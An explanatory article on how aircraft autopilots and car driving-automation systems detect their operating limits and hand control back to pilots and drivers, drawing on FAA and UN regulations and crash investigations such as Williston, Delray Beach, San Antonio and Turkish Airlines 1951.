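# Automatic disengagement at the limits of authority: how aircraft and cars hand control back to people

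## What it means for an automated system to reach its limit

Autopilots and automated driving systems control a vehicle only within limits their designers have set. Near a limit, the system may disengage, meaning it stops controlling the vehicle, and a person has to fly or drive. (A person can also disengage it by command.) Handback is the full transfer of control to that person, from the first warning to stable manual control. A late handback leaves the person too little time to understand the situation and act.

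The autopilot of an ATR 72, a twin-engined turboprop airliner, disengaged while the aircraft had an abnormal tendency to pitch nose-up. The manufacturer later found that this tendency was consistent with ice on the upper surface of the tailplane. Aerossurance's *ATR72 Cognitive Bias Leads to Control Problems* reproduces the findings of British investigators, who attributed the disengagement either to the autopilot's internal monitoring circuitry reacting to the load on its pitch servomotor, or to a manual pitch input.

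On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system controlling its steering and speed. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors too easily misidentify a sign or a bridge abutment as a stopped car. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found no record of braking or evasive steering by the driver or the system, and the driver monitoring system issued no alert in the last five seconds before the crash. The Honda's driver died. BlueCruise had not disengaged and kept steering the Mustang in its lane, even though the situation was beyond what its cruise control could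 handle.

### What the systems control

Aviation regulators call an aircraft's automatic controls, taken together, a flight guidance system. *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to manufacturers, includes three functions in the term. The autopilot moves the control surfaces, typically in pitch, roll and yaw. Autothrust, also called autothrottle, sets engine thrust. The flight director displays steering cues for the pilot to follow. Autopilot and autothrust can disengage separately, so a crew may get back control of thrust while the autopilot stays engaged, or the reverse.

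Driving systems control steering, acceleration and braking, but they differ in how much of the remaining work they do, such as watching the road, responding to events and planning manoeuvres. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades them in levels. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must respond when the system asks them to take over, which is called a transition demand or, often in research papers, a takeover request. At Level 4, the system needs no human fallback within its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its makers designed it. Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-off driving on certain mapped highways, but it is still a Level 2 system because the driver has to watch the road.

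Authority is how much control an automated system may exert, such as how far it may move a control surface or how hard it may steer. It is separate from the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions the system is designed to handle. A car can have enough steering and braking authority and still meet a situation it wasn't designed for, and an autopilot can run out of authority on a route it flies every day.

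A crash in China shows why disengagement and handback need separate words. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h with its navigate-on-autopilot function engaged when it issued a warning about an obstacle at roadworks. The driver took over within a second, according to the company's log as described in KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*. About three seconds and roughly 90 metres later, the car hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h, and all three people on board died. The system disengaged quickly enough, but nobody gained stable control of the car, so the handback was never completed.

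An override is an input that takes priority over the automation while the system is still engaged, such as a pilot pulling on the control column or a driver turning the wheel. A mode is a state of the system that determines what it controls and towards which target. Mode confusion is a person's mistaken belief about which mode is active, or about whether the system is controlling at all. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), defines "driver disengagement" as the system's finding that the driver is currently unable to perceive, decide and intervene safely. Here, "disengagement" on its own always refers to the system, not the driver.

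### Physical authority, design conditions and failure

An automated system reaches the limit of its physical authority when its actuator can do no more. For example, if ice builds up unevenly on an aircraft, the aircraft tends to roll, and the autopilot holds the wings level with a steady opposing command that grows as the ice does. The FAA describes this as a sustained command approaching the autopilot's maximum authority. The flight path may look normal throughout, but the aircraft is out of trim, meaning that it needs a steady control force to hold its path and will move when that force is removed. The crew may therefore not notice the problem until the autopilot disengages, a risk that the FAA tells manufacturers to address in the design.

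A system can also reach the limits of its design conditions while every part is working. The NTSB concluded that the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness was probably beyond the Ford's collision avoidance systems in San Antonio. Automatic emergency braking, which is separate from the cruise control, was switched on but did not request braking. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect the current generation of systems that combine radar and camera data to identify a stopped car with enough confidence in such circumstances. This kind of limit is hard for a system to detect because it would have to recognise the unfamiliar situation using the same sensors that cannot make it out. UNECE acknowledges that Level 2 systems in general may be unable to recognise certain environmental conditions.

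Part of the Ford's limit, though, was a fixed speed of 65 mph, above which the cruise control stopped responding to stationary vehicles. Hands-free BlueCruise was still available up to 80 mph. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system but did not mention the 65 mph threshold. A driver at 75 mph had no ready way of knowing that the car had passed it.

Failure is the loss of a part, a sensor or a signal, and it can also disable the monitor meant to detect it. Sriwijaya Air flight 182, a Boeing 737-500, crashed into the Java Sea within five minutes of leaving Jakarta on 9 January 2021, killing all 62 people on board. As the aircraft climbed, the autothrottle commanded less power, but the right thrust lever did not move back, so the engines produced unequal thrust. Boeing's design included a monitor that used the positions of the spoilers, panels on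 the wing, to check for unequal thrust and disengage the autothrottle before an upset. According to FlightGlobal, the Indonesian investigators believe that an erroneous spoiler signal prevented this. *UPRT Preliminary Thoughts on Sriwijaya 182*, by an FAA specialist (Schroeder, 2021), gives the order of events from the preliminary findings: the thrust levers split, the autopilot disengaged, the aircraft rolled more than 45 degrees to the left, and only then did the autothrottle disengage.

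Real events mix these kinds of limit, so knowing what has failed does not by itself tell a designer which limit the automation will reach. The FAA classifies flying conditions by how unusual they are and whether anything has failed. "Normal" conditions include moderate turbulence and most icing, "rare normal" conditions are severe but fault-free, such as windshear, and "non-normal" conditions usually involve a failure. An inoperative engine is a non-normal condition, but it pushes a working autopilot towards its physical limit, because the autopilot must hold the aircraft straight against uneven thrust. A large fuel imbalance between the wings has the same effect.

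### The person on the other side

Aircraft certification assumes a trained crew who must monitor continuously. The FAA says it requires a warning when the autopilot disengages because a pilot must take manual control immediately. Paragraph (g) of the eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, which limits how far a flight guidance system may endanger the aircraft, assumes that the pilot begins corrective action "within a reasonable period of time".

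Training does not guarantee that pilots will monitor the automation. The two pilots of Sriwijaya 182 had about 18,000 and 5,000 flying hours, but AIN's *SJ 182 crash highlights throttle failure and crew error* (2022) reported that Indonesian officials indicated they could have done more to monitor the engine readings, the thrust levers and the bank angle. The conditions that take an autopilot to its limit are also uncommon, and the FAA notes that their rarity may affect how well a crew detects them and responds in time.

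A Level 2 driver has formally much the same duty as a pilot, to supervise continuously, but has far less support in doing so. UN Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to provide educational material, but its drafters acknowledge that no approval authority can ensure drivers read or understand it. They also say that the better the system performs, the more a driver trusts it and the less closely the driver watches. In San Antonio, the Ford driver was looking back and forth between the road and the central screen, and looked at the road for at most 0.4 of the last five seconds. The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to that distraction, which it traced to overreliance on the automation.

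At Level 3, a driver who looks away is using the system as intended. The manufacturer promises that the system will handle every situation reasonably expected within its ODD and will issue a transition demand when the driver has to take over. The system, rather than the driver, therefore has to detect the limit. The handback is also harder, because the driver may not have seen the road for several minutes. A warning time that suits a supervising pilot could be too short for this driver, and this causes most of the difficulty in designing a Level 3 handback.

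### The rules and their status

The binding US rule for airliners is 14 CFR 25.1329. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) introduced the current version, which took effect on 11 May 2006 for new designs and significant product changes. It also removed significant differences from the European standard. The text in force in June 2026 still carried its 2006 date. The accompanying advisory circular, AC 25.1329-1C, describes one acceptable way to comply but is not binding. The FAA issued it on 27 October 2014 and published Change 1 on 24 May 2016 in *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016). The agency now lists the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014) as active, and this version keeps the original issue date.

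Many of the international rules for cars come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UNECE body. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3. According to the amendment history in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, it entered into force on 22 January 2021 for highway speeds up to 60 km/h, and amendments in force since 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes. UN Regulation 171, in force since 22 September 2024, covers Level 2 systems, under the name "driver control assistance systems", and leaves the driver responsible at all times.

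In June 2026 the World Forum adopted two parallel texts on automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task. One is a UN regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other is a global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), under a 1998 agreement that also serves countries with other certification systems, such as the United States. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said that both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

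The UN regulation is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it would take effect in about a month, but the formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) still lists it as a draft, with the provisional number 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member states object within six months of the notice date.

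China has its own mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026. The industry ministry released it on 4 August 2026, and it is due to apply from 1 July 2027 to passenger and goods vehicles, but not to automated parking (Xinhua, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). TechNode notes that it replaces a recommended standard from 2024. A Level 3 system will have to monitor whether the driver is able to take over (蔺, *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*, Beijing Business Today, 2026). A separate mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, where the driver keeps supervising, applies from 1 January 2027 (AutoTechInsight, *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems*, 2026).

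### The steps of a handback

An automated system needs defined limits on what it may do. It must detect when it has reached one and determine whether to stay engaged, do less or disengage. Before disengaging, it must warn the person where it can, and it must keep any transient small. A transient is a disturbance of the controls or flight path that neither the pilot nor the weather caused. A car asks its driver to take over by issuing a transition demand. How early it must do so depends on how long drivers need to resume control, usually measured as the takeover time from the demand to the first effective control action. The displays must always show who is in control. If nobody takes over, the car must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre by itself, usually a controlled stop. Manufacturers and authorities test all of this before approval, and afterwards they rely on what the vehicles record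 in service.

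## Setting the limits of what the system may do

An autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces through actuators called servos. A servo powerful enough to hold the aircraft steady in any conditions could also, after a fault, roll or pitch it into a dangerous position before the pilot reacted. Manufacturers therefore limit the servo's authority. The legal reason is paragraph (g) of the US rule for airliners (eCFR), which prohibits a flight guidance system from putting hazardous loads on the aircraft or creating hazardous deviations in its flight path, even when it malfunctions. The helicopter rule in the *Code of Federal Regulations* (2024) sets nearly the same condition. Under both rules, the pilot is expected to step in, so how much authority is safe depends on how long the pilot takes.

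An autopilot with little authority can do little harm when it fails, but it also reaches its limit more often when it is working properly. A smaller build-up of ice or a smaller fuel imbalance is enough to use up its authority, and if it then disengages, the pilot takes over an aircraft that is out of trim. The designer needs to set the limit low enough that the pilot can recover from a fault, but high enough that the autopilot can cope with the weather and failures the aircraft will meet in service.

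### The pilot's assumed reaction time

The FAA's circular on flight guidance systems divides the pilot's delay into two parts, one of which is recognition time. This lasts until a pilot flying without an outside view could be expected to see the need for action. For a "hardover", a fault that drives a control rapidly to its limit, recognition time should not normally be less than 1 second, and a manufacturer that claims less has to justify it. The pilot has to feel the aircraft move, notice an excessive bank angle or receive an alert, because movement of the control column or wheel alone does not count as recognition.

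Reaction time runs from recognition to the start of the recovery, and the FAA varies it with how closely the pilot is likely to be watching:

| Phase of flight | Assumed reaction time after recognition |
|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 3 seconds |
| Manoeuvring flight | 1 second |
| Approach | 1 second |
| Final phase of landing, for example below 80 feet | None |

The total is therefore at least 4 seconds in cruise and 2 seconds in a turn. These times are assumptions for judging a design. Measured human reaction times, covered in a later section, can differ.

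A roll fault shows how these times limit authority. For manoeuvring flight, the FAA assumes that the fault begins at a normal bank angle, and says that the bank should not exceed 60 degrees once the recognition and reaction times have passed. If the aircraft is already turning at 30 degrees of bank, the fault can add at most another 30 degrees in 2 seconds:

(60° − 30°) ÷ (1 s + 1 s) = 15° per second

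The manufacturer then has to restrict the servo so that a fault can't roll the aircraft faster than this on average, even at the most critical speed, weight and loading. The limit depends heavily on the assumed delay. With a 3-second reaction time, it would be only 7.5 degrees per second. If an aircraft were rolling at 15 degrees per second and the pilot took one second longer than assumed, the recovery would start at 75 degrees of bank.

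Because 15 degrees per second is an average, it doesn't show how fast the aircraft is rolling when the pilot acts. If the roll rate grew steadily from zero, the aircraft would reach 60 degrees after 2 seconds while rolling at 30 degrees per second, and would go well past that angle before the recovery took effect. Staying under the 60-degree ceiling is not enough on its own, because the FAA also expects the pilot to be able to return the aircraft to a normal attitude without dangerous manoeuvres or excessive control forces.

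Servos also vary from one unit to the next. The FAA tells manufacturers to consider tolerances in servo authority, servo clutch settings, control friction and sensors where these significantly affect the autopilot's limits. As an illustration, suppose authority varies by 10% either way and the roll rate after a fault is proportional to it. The strongest unit must stay within 15 degrees per second, so the nominal design can allow only about 13.6, and the weakest unit will reach about 12.3. An aircraft with the weakest servo will then run out of authority in milder conditions than others of the same model, although all meet the same specification.

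Limited authority gives much less protection against a "slowover", a fault that moves the controls gradually. A roll rate of 1 degree per second is far below the limit in the example, but it would still take an aircraft from level flight to 60 degrees of bank in a minute. The FAA accepts that pilots in cruise may not recognise a slow roll for a significant period unless the aircraft has a bank angle alert. An altitude alert can be expected to reveal a slow climb or descent.

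An aircraft close to the ground may not have enough height to recover from a fault, so manufacturers also set a minimum height for using the autopilot. For use after take-off, the FAA bases this minimum on several factors, including the height at which a crew could reasonably be expected to engage the autopilot, typically 100 feet or more, and how the aircraft would respond to a fault. On approach, the minimum depends partly on how far the aircraft would sink below its intended path after the worst fault. The calculation assumes a fairly gentle recovery, with no more than about 0.5 g of extra acceleration.

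### Normal, rare normal and non-normal conditions

Fault recovery sets a maximum for authority. How much authority the autopilot needs depends on the conditions it will fly in, which the FAA groups into three classes:

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Normal | No failures; light to moderate winds, gusts and turbulence; most icing |
| Rare normal | Strong winds that greatly change the flight path; windshear; severe turbulence; icing from large drops; asymmetric icing |
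| Non-normal | An inoperative engine; a large fuel imbalance; loss of one or more hydraulic systems; failed ice protection; landing gear locked down for a ferry flight |

The boundary between normal and rare normal conditions depends largely on whether the crew could lose control. In moderate turbulence, the aircraft may change height and attitude but remains under positive control. In severe turbulence or large gusts, it may be out of control for a moment. Asymmetric icing is classed as rare normal because it requires a sustained command from the autopilot.

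In normal conditions, the autopilot has to control the aircraft smoothly and at least as well as the FAA would expect of a pilot doing a similar task. In the other two classes of conditions, it may perform worse, but it must remain safe and predictable, including during brief excursions outside the normal flight envelope (the range of speeds and attitudes for ordinary operation). If the autopilot can't operate safely in some conditions, the manufacturer has to include a limitation in the aircraft's flight manual.

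The FAA does not expect an autopilot to have enough authority for everything on these lists. It accepts that the autopilot may disengage near its limit in rare normal and non-normal conditions, if the disengagement meets the criteria for warnings and transients. It also does not require the autopilot to disengage whenever conditions become difficult, because automation may help the crew considerably at such times, though it can also mask the problem.

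Automatic trim can reduce the authority the servo needs in pitch by taking over steady loads. The FAA says pitch trim should work fast enough to prevent excessive control deflections or a shortage of authority. For roll and yaw, the FAA's circular refers to automatic trim only "if installed". Without it, the servo must keep countering a lopsided load, such as uneven ice, and has less authority left for gusts.

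The FAA admits that the classification will always be somewhat subjective, and that the same conditions can affect different aircraft models very differently. The legal limit on the disturbance at disengagement is stricter in normal conditions than in the other two classes, so a manufacturer that classes a condition as rare normal is allowed a rougher handback in it.

### Declaring where a car may drive itself

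The reasoning behind a limited servo does not apply to a Level 3 car, because its driver may be looking away and cannot be relied on to counter a fault within a second or two. Weak brakes would also make the car less safe. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the United Nations' rules for Level 3 lane keeping, requires the system to brake as hard as the car can if a collision is imminent and nothing less would be enough. Safety depends more on limiting the conditions in which the system may operate, known as its operational design domain (ODD), than on limiting its power.

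Paragraph 6.2.3 of the regulation sets the conditions for switching the system on. The driver has to activate it deliberately, and all of the following must be true:

- The driver is in the seat with the belt fastened.
- The driver is available to take over.
- No failure affects the system's safe operation or functionality.
- The unit that records who is in control is working.
- The environment and the infrastructure allow the system to operate.
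- The system has passed its self-check.
- The road is closed to pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier or other separation between opposing directions of traffic.

If any of these conditions stops being true, the system must immediately issue a transition demand, unless the regulation specifies otherwise. The same list therefore sets both the entry and exit conditions.

The regulation itself fixes the type of road but leaves much of the fifth condition to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must declare the types of situation that will trigger a transition demand, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. It must also describe how the system detects and compensates for conditions that shorten its sensors' range. The system can prevent activation, slow the car down or return control to the driver. The technical service, the body that tests vehicles for the approval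 authority, assesses these strategies.

The manufacturer declares a specified maximum speed, the highest at which the system works in the best conditions. This speed can't exceed 130 km/h, and it can exceed 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes by itself during a minimum risk manoeuvre. While driving, the system has to work out a maximum operational speed for the current weather and the state of the sensors. The car's actual speed may be lower still because of traffic.

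### Checking speed against detection range

The specified maximum speed has to match how far ahead the car can detect an obstacle. The United Nations regulation gives minimum ranges based on braking at 5 m/s². Stopping distance under constant braking is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, this comes to about 130 metres, and the regulation requires a range of 150 metres. The same check can be made at other speeds:

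| Maximum speed | Required range | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Distance left over | Time to cover it at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 18 m | 1.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49 m | 11 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 13 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 20 m | 0.5 s |

At 80 km/h and above, the car has about half a second before it must be braking at the full 5 m/s². The regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target and generate a control signal, so the half-second mostly has to cover the time the brakes take to build up force. The declared range must also allow for sensors deteriorating over the vehicle's life.

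The ranges are too short for the system to rely on the driver. At 130 km/h, a car covers 150 metres in just over 4 seconds, which may not be enough time for someone who has been looking at a screen to take over. The regulation therefore requires the active system to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any speed up to its maximum operational speed.

A range of 150 metres is not enough for 130 km/h in all weather. If fog reduced the range to 75 metres, the regulation's figures would allow only 90 km/h. If a slippery road limited braking to 3 m/s², a car with the full 150 metres and a half-second margin could safely travel at up to about 103 km/h. The regulation acknowledges that braking at 5 m/s² is not always achievable, and requires the system to adapt its maximum speed to the actual range and braking capability. This works only if the system can determine how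 slippery the road is and the current range of its sensors.

### A limit on steering

Steering systems for cars have an authority limit similar to an autopilot's. UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, limits the lateral (sideways) acceleration that a lane-keeping system may produce in a bend. A 2020 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* would have raised the maximum to 4 m/s² at up to 60 km/h, falling to 3 m/s² at 80 km/h, which implies that the existing limit was 3 m/s². The tightest curve the system can follow has a radius equal to the speed squared divided by the lateral acceleration limit, or about 435 metres at 130 km/h if the limit is also 3 m/s² at that speed.

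On a tighter curve, the system has to slow down or it will reach its steering limit. On a bend with a radius of 300 metres, for example, it can travel at no more than about 108 km/h. At 60 km/h, the proposed higher limit would have reduced the minimum radius from about 93 metres to 69, so the system could have stayed within its limit on many more ordinary bends. The higher limit would not have applied in heavy rain or at temperatures of 4°C and below.

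The proposal, from the European electric mobility association AVERE, divided the UN working party on automated vehicles. The European Commission, South Korea and the United Kingdom supported it, while Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had concerns. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs, the Dutch expert argued that the handling problems one manufacturer reported came from its own design choices, not the regulation. The group did not agree in February 2020, and the Netherlands opposed a revised version a year later (GlobalAutoRegs).

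### Limits that the car does not enforce: Williston and Delray Beach

A manufacturer can define an ODD and still let drivers use the system outside it. Two fatal crashes in Florida involving Tesla's Autopilot led to a dispute between US agencies over this practice. Autopilot, a Level 2 system in both cars, combines adaptive cruise control with a steering function called Autosteer.

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph near Williston when a lorry turned left across its path. The car passed under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and the driver died. The NTSB found that Autopilot was not designed to identify crossing traffic and did not do so. Neither the automation nor the driver braked, although either the car driver or the lorry driver could have seen the other vehicle in time to prevent the crash. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected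 the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time.

The owner's manual said Autosteer was intended only for highways and limited-access roads, which vehicles can enter and leave only by ramps. The road at Williston was a divided highway with ordinary junctions. The NTSB distinguished between hard constraints, which the car enforces, and soft constraints, which are only instructions to the driver. The seat belt requirement was a hard constraint, but the restriction to limited-access roads was a soft one.

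The car used satellite positioning, map data and camera readings of speed signs to determine the road type and speed limit. On a road without a central divider, which it classed as "non-preferred", it limited the driver to 5 mph over the speed limit. It classed the highway where the crash happened as "preferred" and allowed up to 90 mph there. Tesla therefore used road type to restrict speed, but not to decide whether Autopilot should be available.

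The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it blamed on overreliance on the automation. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, because the design allowed long periods of inattention and use contrary to Tesla's own warnings. It recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers of Level 2 systems add safeguards to limit use of the systems to the conditions they were designed for. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to develop a way to verify those safeguards. It also asked two trade associations to tell their members why such safeguards matter.

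Tesla changed Autopilot in September 2016, before the NTSB issued its report. The update shortened the time a driver could keep their hands off the wheel and made the timing of warnings depend partly on the type of road. After three warnings, Autosteer would switch off and stay unavailable for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. The NTSB pointed out that drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

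NHTSA, by contrast, found no defect in the design of Tesla's collision avoidance systems. None of the manufacturers it contacted said that their automatic emergency braking, up to the 2016 model year, was designed for crossing traffic either. NHTSA's 2016 policy on automated vehicles applied the ODD concept mainly to Levels 3 to 5. The NTSB argued that the concept was just as important at Level 2, because Level 2 systems have more limitations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, had likewise told NHTSA that driving systems should enforce their own ODD instead of relying on users.

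A very similar crash followed on 1 March 2019 in Delray Beach. A lorry pulled out of a farm driveway at about 11 mph, and a Tesla Model 3 hit its trailer at 69 mph, killing the car's driver. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) counted 34 side roads and private driveways along the surrounding 5 miles of highway. The driver had turned on cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. The system detected no steering force from him during the last 7.7 seconds, and neither he nor the car braked.

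This time the NTSB was more direct about the ODD. Its statement of probable cause again began with the lorry driver's failure to give way and the inattention of the car's driver, Jeremy Banner, but the contributing factors now included Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. According to *Jeremy Banner Trusted Tesla's Autopilot Too Much*, a report on the investigation, Tesla said that Autopilot wasn't designed to detect lorries crossing a highway. That explains why the car didn't brake, but it also supports the NTSB's case for making the system unavailable on roads where lorries cross. IMPO's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash* described NHTSA as still reluctant to regulate driver assistance.

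A hard limit might not have saved either driver. Both lorry drivers failed to give way, and a Tesla driver steering manually could still have been distracted. But at Delray Beach, Autosteer had been on for less than 10 seconds, and without it the driver would have had to steer during that time. Restricting the system to limited-access roads would at least have kept it away from crossing traffic, which it could not detect.

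Road type is only one part of an ODD, however. The Ford in the San Antonio crash was on an interstate, where there is no crossing traffic, but was going too fast for its cruise control to respond to a stopped car. UN Regulation 157, which applies to Level 3 systems and did not cover the Ford, allows a system to be active at 75 mph only if it can stop from that speed for a stationary vehicle.

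## Detecting that the limit has been reached

A Level 3 car has to check its operating conditions continuously to issue a transition demand on time. It can easily check its own speed and whether the driver's seat belt is fastened. Fog or a lane closed with cones is harder to detect, because the car has to recognise it with the same sensors it uses for driving. Aircraft have a similar problem when ice or water affects the instruments that supply data to the autopilot.

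A detector can miss a limit, which leaves the automation in control of a situation it can't handle. It can also raise a false alarm, which makes a person take over for no reason. After enough false alarms, people may stop taking them seriously. A more sensitive detector usually misses fewer limits but raises more false alarms.

### Comparing and voting among sensors

The simplest way to detect a faulty sensor is to fit another one and compare them. If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. With three, a computer can reject the one that disagrees with the other two, or use the middle value, and keep working. Healthy sensors never agree exactly, so designers set how large a difference must be, and how long it must last, before it counts as a fault.

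Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 with 135 people on board, crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport on 25 February 2009, killing nine. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground with reflected radio waves. At about 1,950 feet, the left one read −8 feet. The Dutch Safety Board found that the autothrottle used this altimeter alone, and the altimeter had not marked its signal as faulty. The autothrottle therefore cut the engines to idle, as it normally does just before touchdown.

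The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked properly, so it kept the aircraft on the glide path. With the engines at idle, it could do this only by raising the nose, so the aircraft lost speed. The crew did not notice in time. They had joined the glide path from above and expected low thrust at first. When the stall warning began at about 460 feet, the first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the autothrottle was still engaged and moved them back. The crew set full thrust about nine seconds after the warning began, too late to recover.

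Comparing the two altimeters would have shown a difference of nearly 2,000 feet. It could not have identified the faulty one, but the autothrottle could have been designed to cut thrust for landing only if both altimeters showed that the aircraft was close to the ground. A plausibility check would also have worked, since an aircraft cannot be 8 feet below the runway while its barometric altimeter puts it near 2,000 feet.

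Voting among three sensors did not prevent the loss of XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320 on a check flight near Perpignan, France, on 27 November 2008. To keep the aircraft from stalling, its computers used three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft. French investigators found that workers had rinsed the aircraft a few days earlier without protecting the sensors, and that water had got into two of them. The water froze during cruise, and both vanes stuck at almost the same angle. The third vane still worked, but the computers rejected it because it disagreed with the other two.

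The crew then slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet to test its protection against stalling. The protection didn't activate because the computers were using the frozen values. As the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim moved the horizontal stabiliser to its full nose-up position. The stall warning sounded, and the crew applied full thrust, which pitched the nose up further. By then the flight controls had reverted to a mode without automatic trim, and the crew did not trim by hand. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea, killing all seven people on board.

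Voting assumes that sensors fail independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three sensors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 in 100 million:

3 × (1/10,000)² = 0.00000003

If there is also a 1 in 200,000 chance that a single event, such as careless washing, disables two sensors together, the total rises to about 5 in a million, nearly 170 times higher. A fourth identical sensor would help little if the same water could reach it. Ice can affect every sensor of one type at once, as it did with the airspeed probes on Air France flight 447 in 2009.

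Designers can reduce this risk by checking sensors against other kinds of measurement. In level flight, for example, the angle of attack has to increase as an aircraft slows down, so two vanes that do not move during a large loss of speed are suspect even if their readings agree.

### Watching for a sustained command

The sustained servo command that the FAA associates with uneven icing is an earlier sign of trouble than a change in the flight path. A monitor can detect it by measuring the command's size and duration. Duration matters because a gust can also require nearly full authority, but only briefly.

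Suppose that a monitor reacts when the command stays above 80% of authority for 5 seconds. A gust that takes the command to 90% for 2 seconds does not trigger it. If ice adds 1% of authority every 10 seconds, the command takes 200 seconds to grow from 80% to 100%, so the monitor reacts 195 seconds before the limit. At 2% per second, it reacts only 5 seconds before the limit. If a failure uses up all the authority at once, the monitor can only confirm that the autopilot has already reached its limit.

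A monitor that also measures how fast the command is growing could react earlier when the command grows quickly. It would also react to some gusts that would have passed harmlessly, so the designer has to choose between earlier warnings and fewer false ones.

Automatic trim complicates this check because it takes the steady load off the servo, so the servo command can look normal while the trim approaches the end of its travel. A monitor therefore has to track the trim as well as the servo. On flight 888T, automatic trim moved the stabiliser to its full nose-up position, although the crew were flying by hand.

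### Checking the range of the sensors

The range at which a car can detect an obstacle changes with the weather, the light and dirt on the sensors. UN Regulation 157 requires a self-check that continuously checks for system failures and monitors the sensors' detection range. These need different tests, because a camera with no electrical fault can still produce a useless picture when the sun shines straight into it.

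The regulation also grades failures by severity. The loss of a single sensor is a failure of the lane-keeping system, but it is severe only if something else also affects safe operation. The car's system therefore has to assess faults together with current conditions. For example, a failed radar may matter little on a clear day if the cameras can compensate, but a great deal in fog.

A car can estimate its sensors' range by recording how far away other vehicles are when the sensors first detect them. If vehicles normally appear at 150 metres but now appear at 70, the range has probably fallen. This method requires other traffic. When the sensors detect nothing in the distance, the road may be clear or the sensors may be unable to detect what is on it. The car can instead look for signs of poor visibility, such as low contrast in the camera image or laser light scattered back by fog.

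These estimates take time. If a car travelling at 130 km/h averages its measurements over 5 seconds to avoid reacting to brief disturbances, it can travel 180 metres into a fog bank before the estimate fully reflects the fog. That is more than the 150-metre range the regulation requires at this speed.

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system that relies on cameras, can detect poor visibility and respond properly. The agency opened the case in October 2024, covering about 2.4 million vehicles, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one of them, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. (An earlier investigation dealt with Teslas on Autopilot that hit parked emergency vehicles.)

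In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, to an engineering analysis, in which the agency examines a suspected defect in more depth and may then seek a recall. The agency is concerned that the software meant to detect degraded camera images either did not recognise the problem or warned the driver only just before the crash. A driver who is supervising properly may notice fog or glare without a warning, but can't see the camera's image, and glare that badly affects a camera may look manageable to a person.

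### Checking position and weather against the ODD

A car can compare its position with a map to check whether it is on a road it was designed for. This is the most reliable of the ODD checks, because satellite positioning and a stored map do not depend on the car recognising anything ahead. It also gives plenty of notice. The United Nations calls a motorway exit a "planned event" because it is known in advance, for instance when the driver activates the system.

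The regulation defines "unplanned events" as situations that are unknown in advance but very likely to happen. Its examples include roadworks, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a truck. Some of these become planned events if someone sends the car the information in advance. This is possible for scheduled closures, which road authorities usually know about days ahead, but not for a load that fell a few seconds ago.

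Under California rules from April 2026, local emergency officials can send manufacturers a temporary "do not enter" zone, Sierra Daily News reported. Driverless cars already inside the zone must leave, and no others may enter. A car can detect this limit by comparing its position with the zone, but the check depends on how quickly the information reaches the car. A car that receives updates every 10 minutes can travel nearly 17 kilometres at 100 km/h before it receives notice of a new closure.

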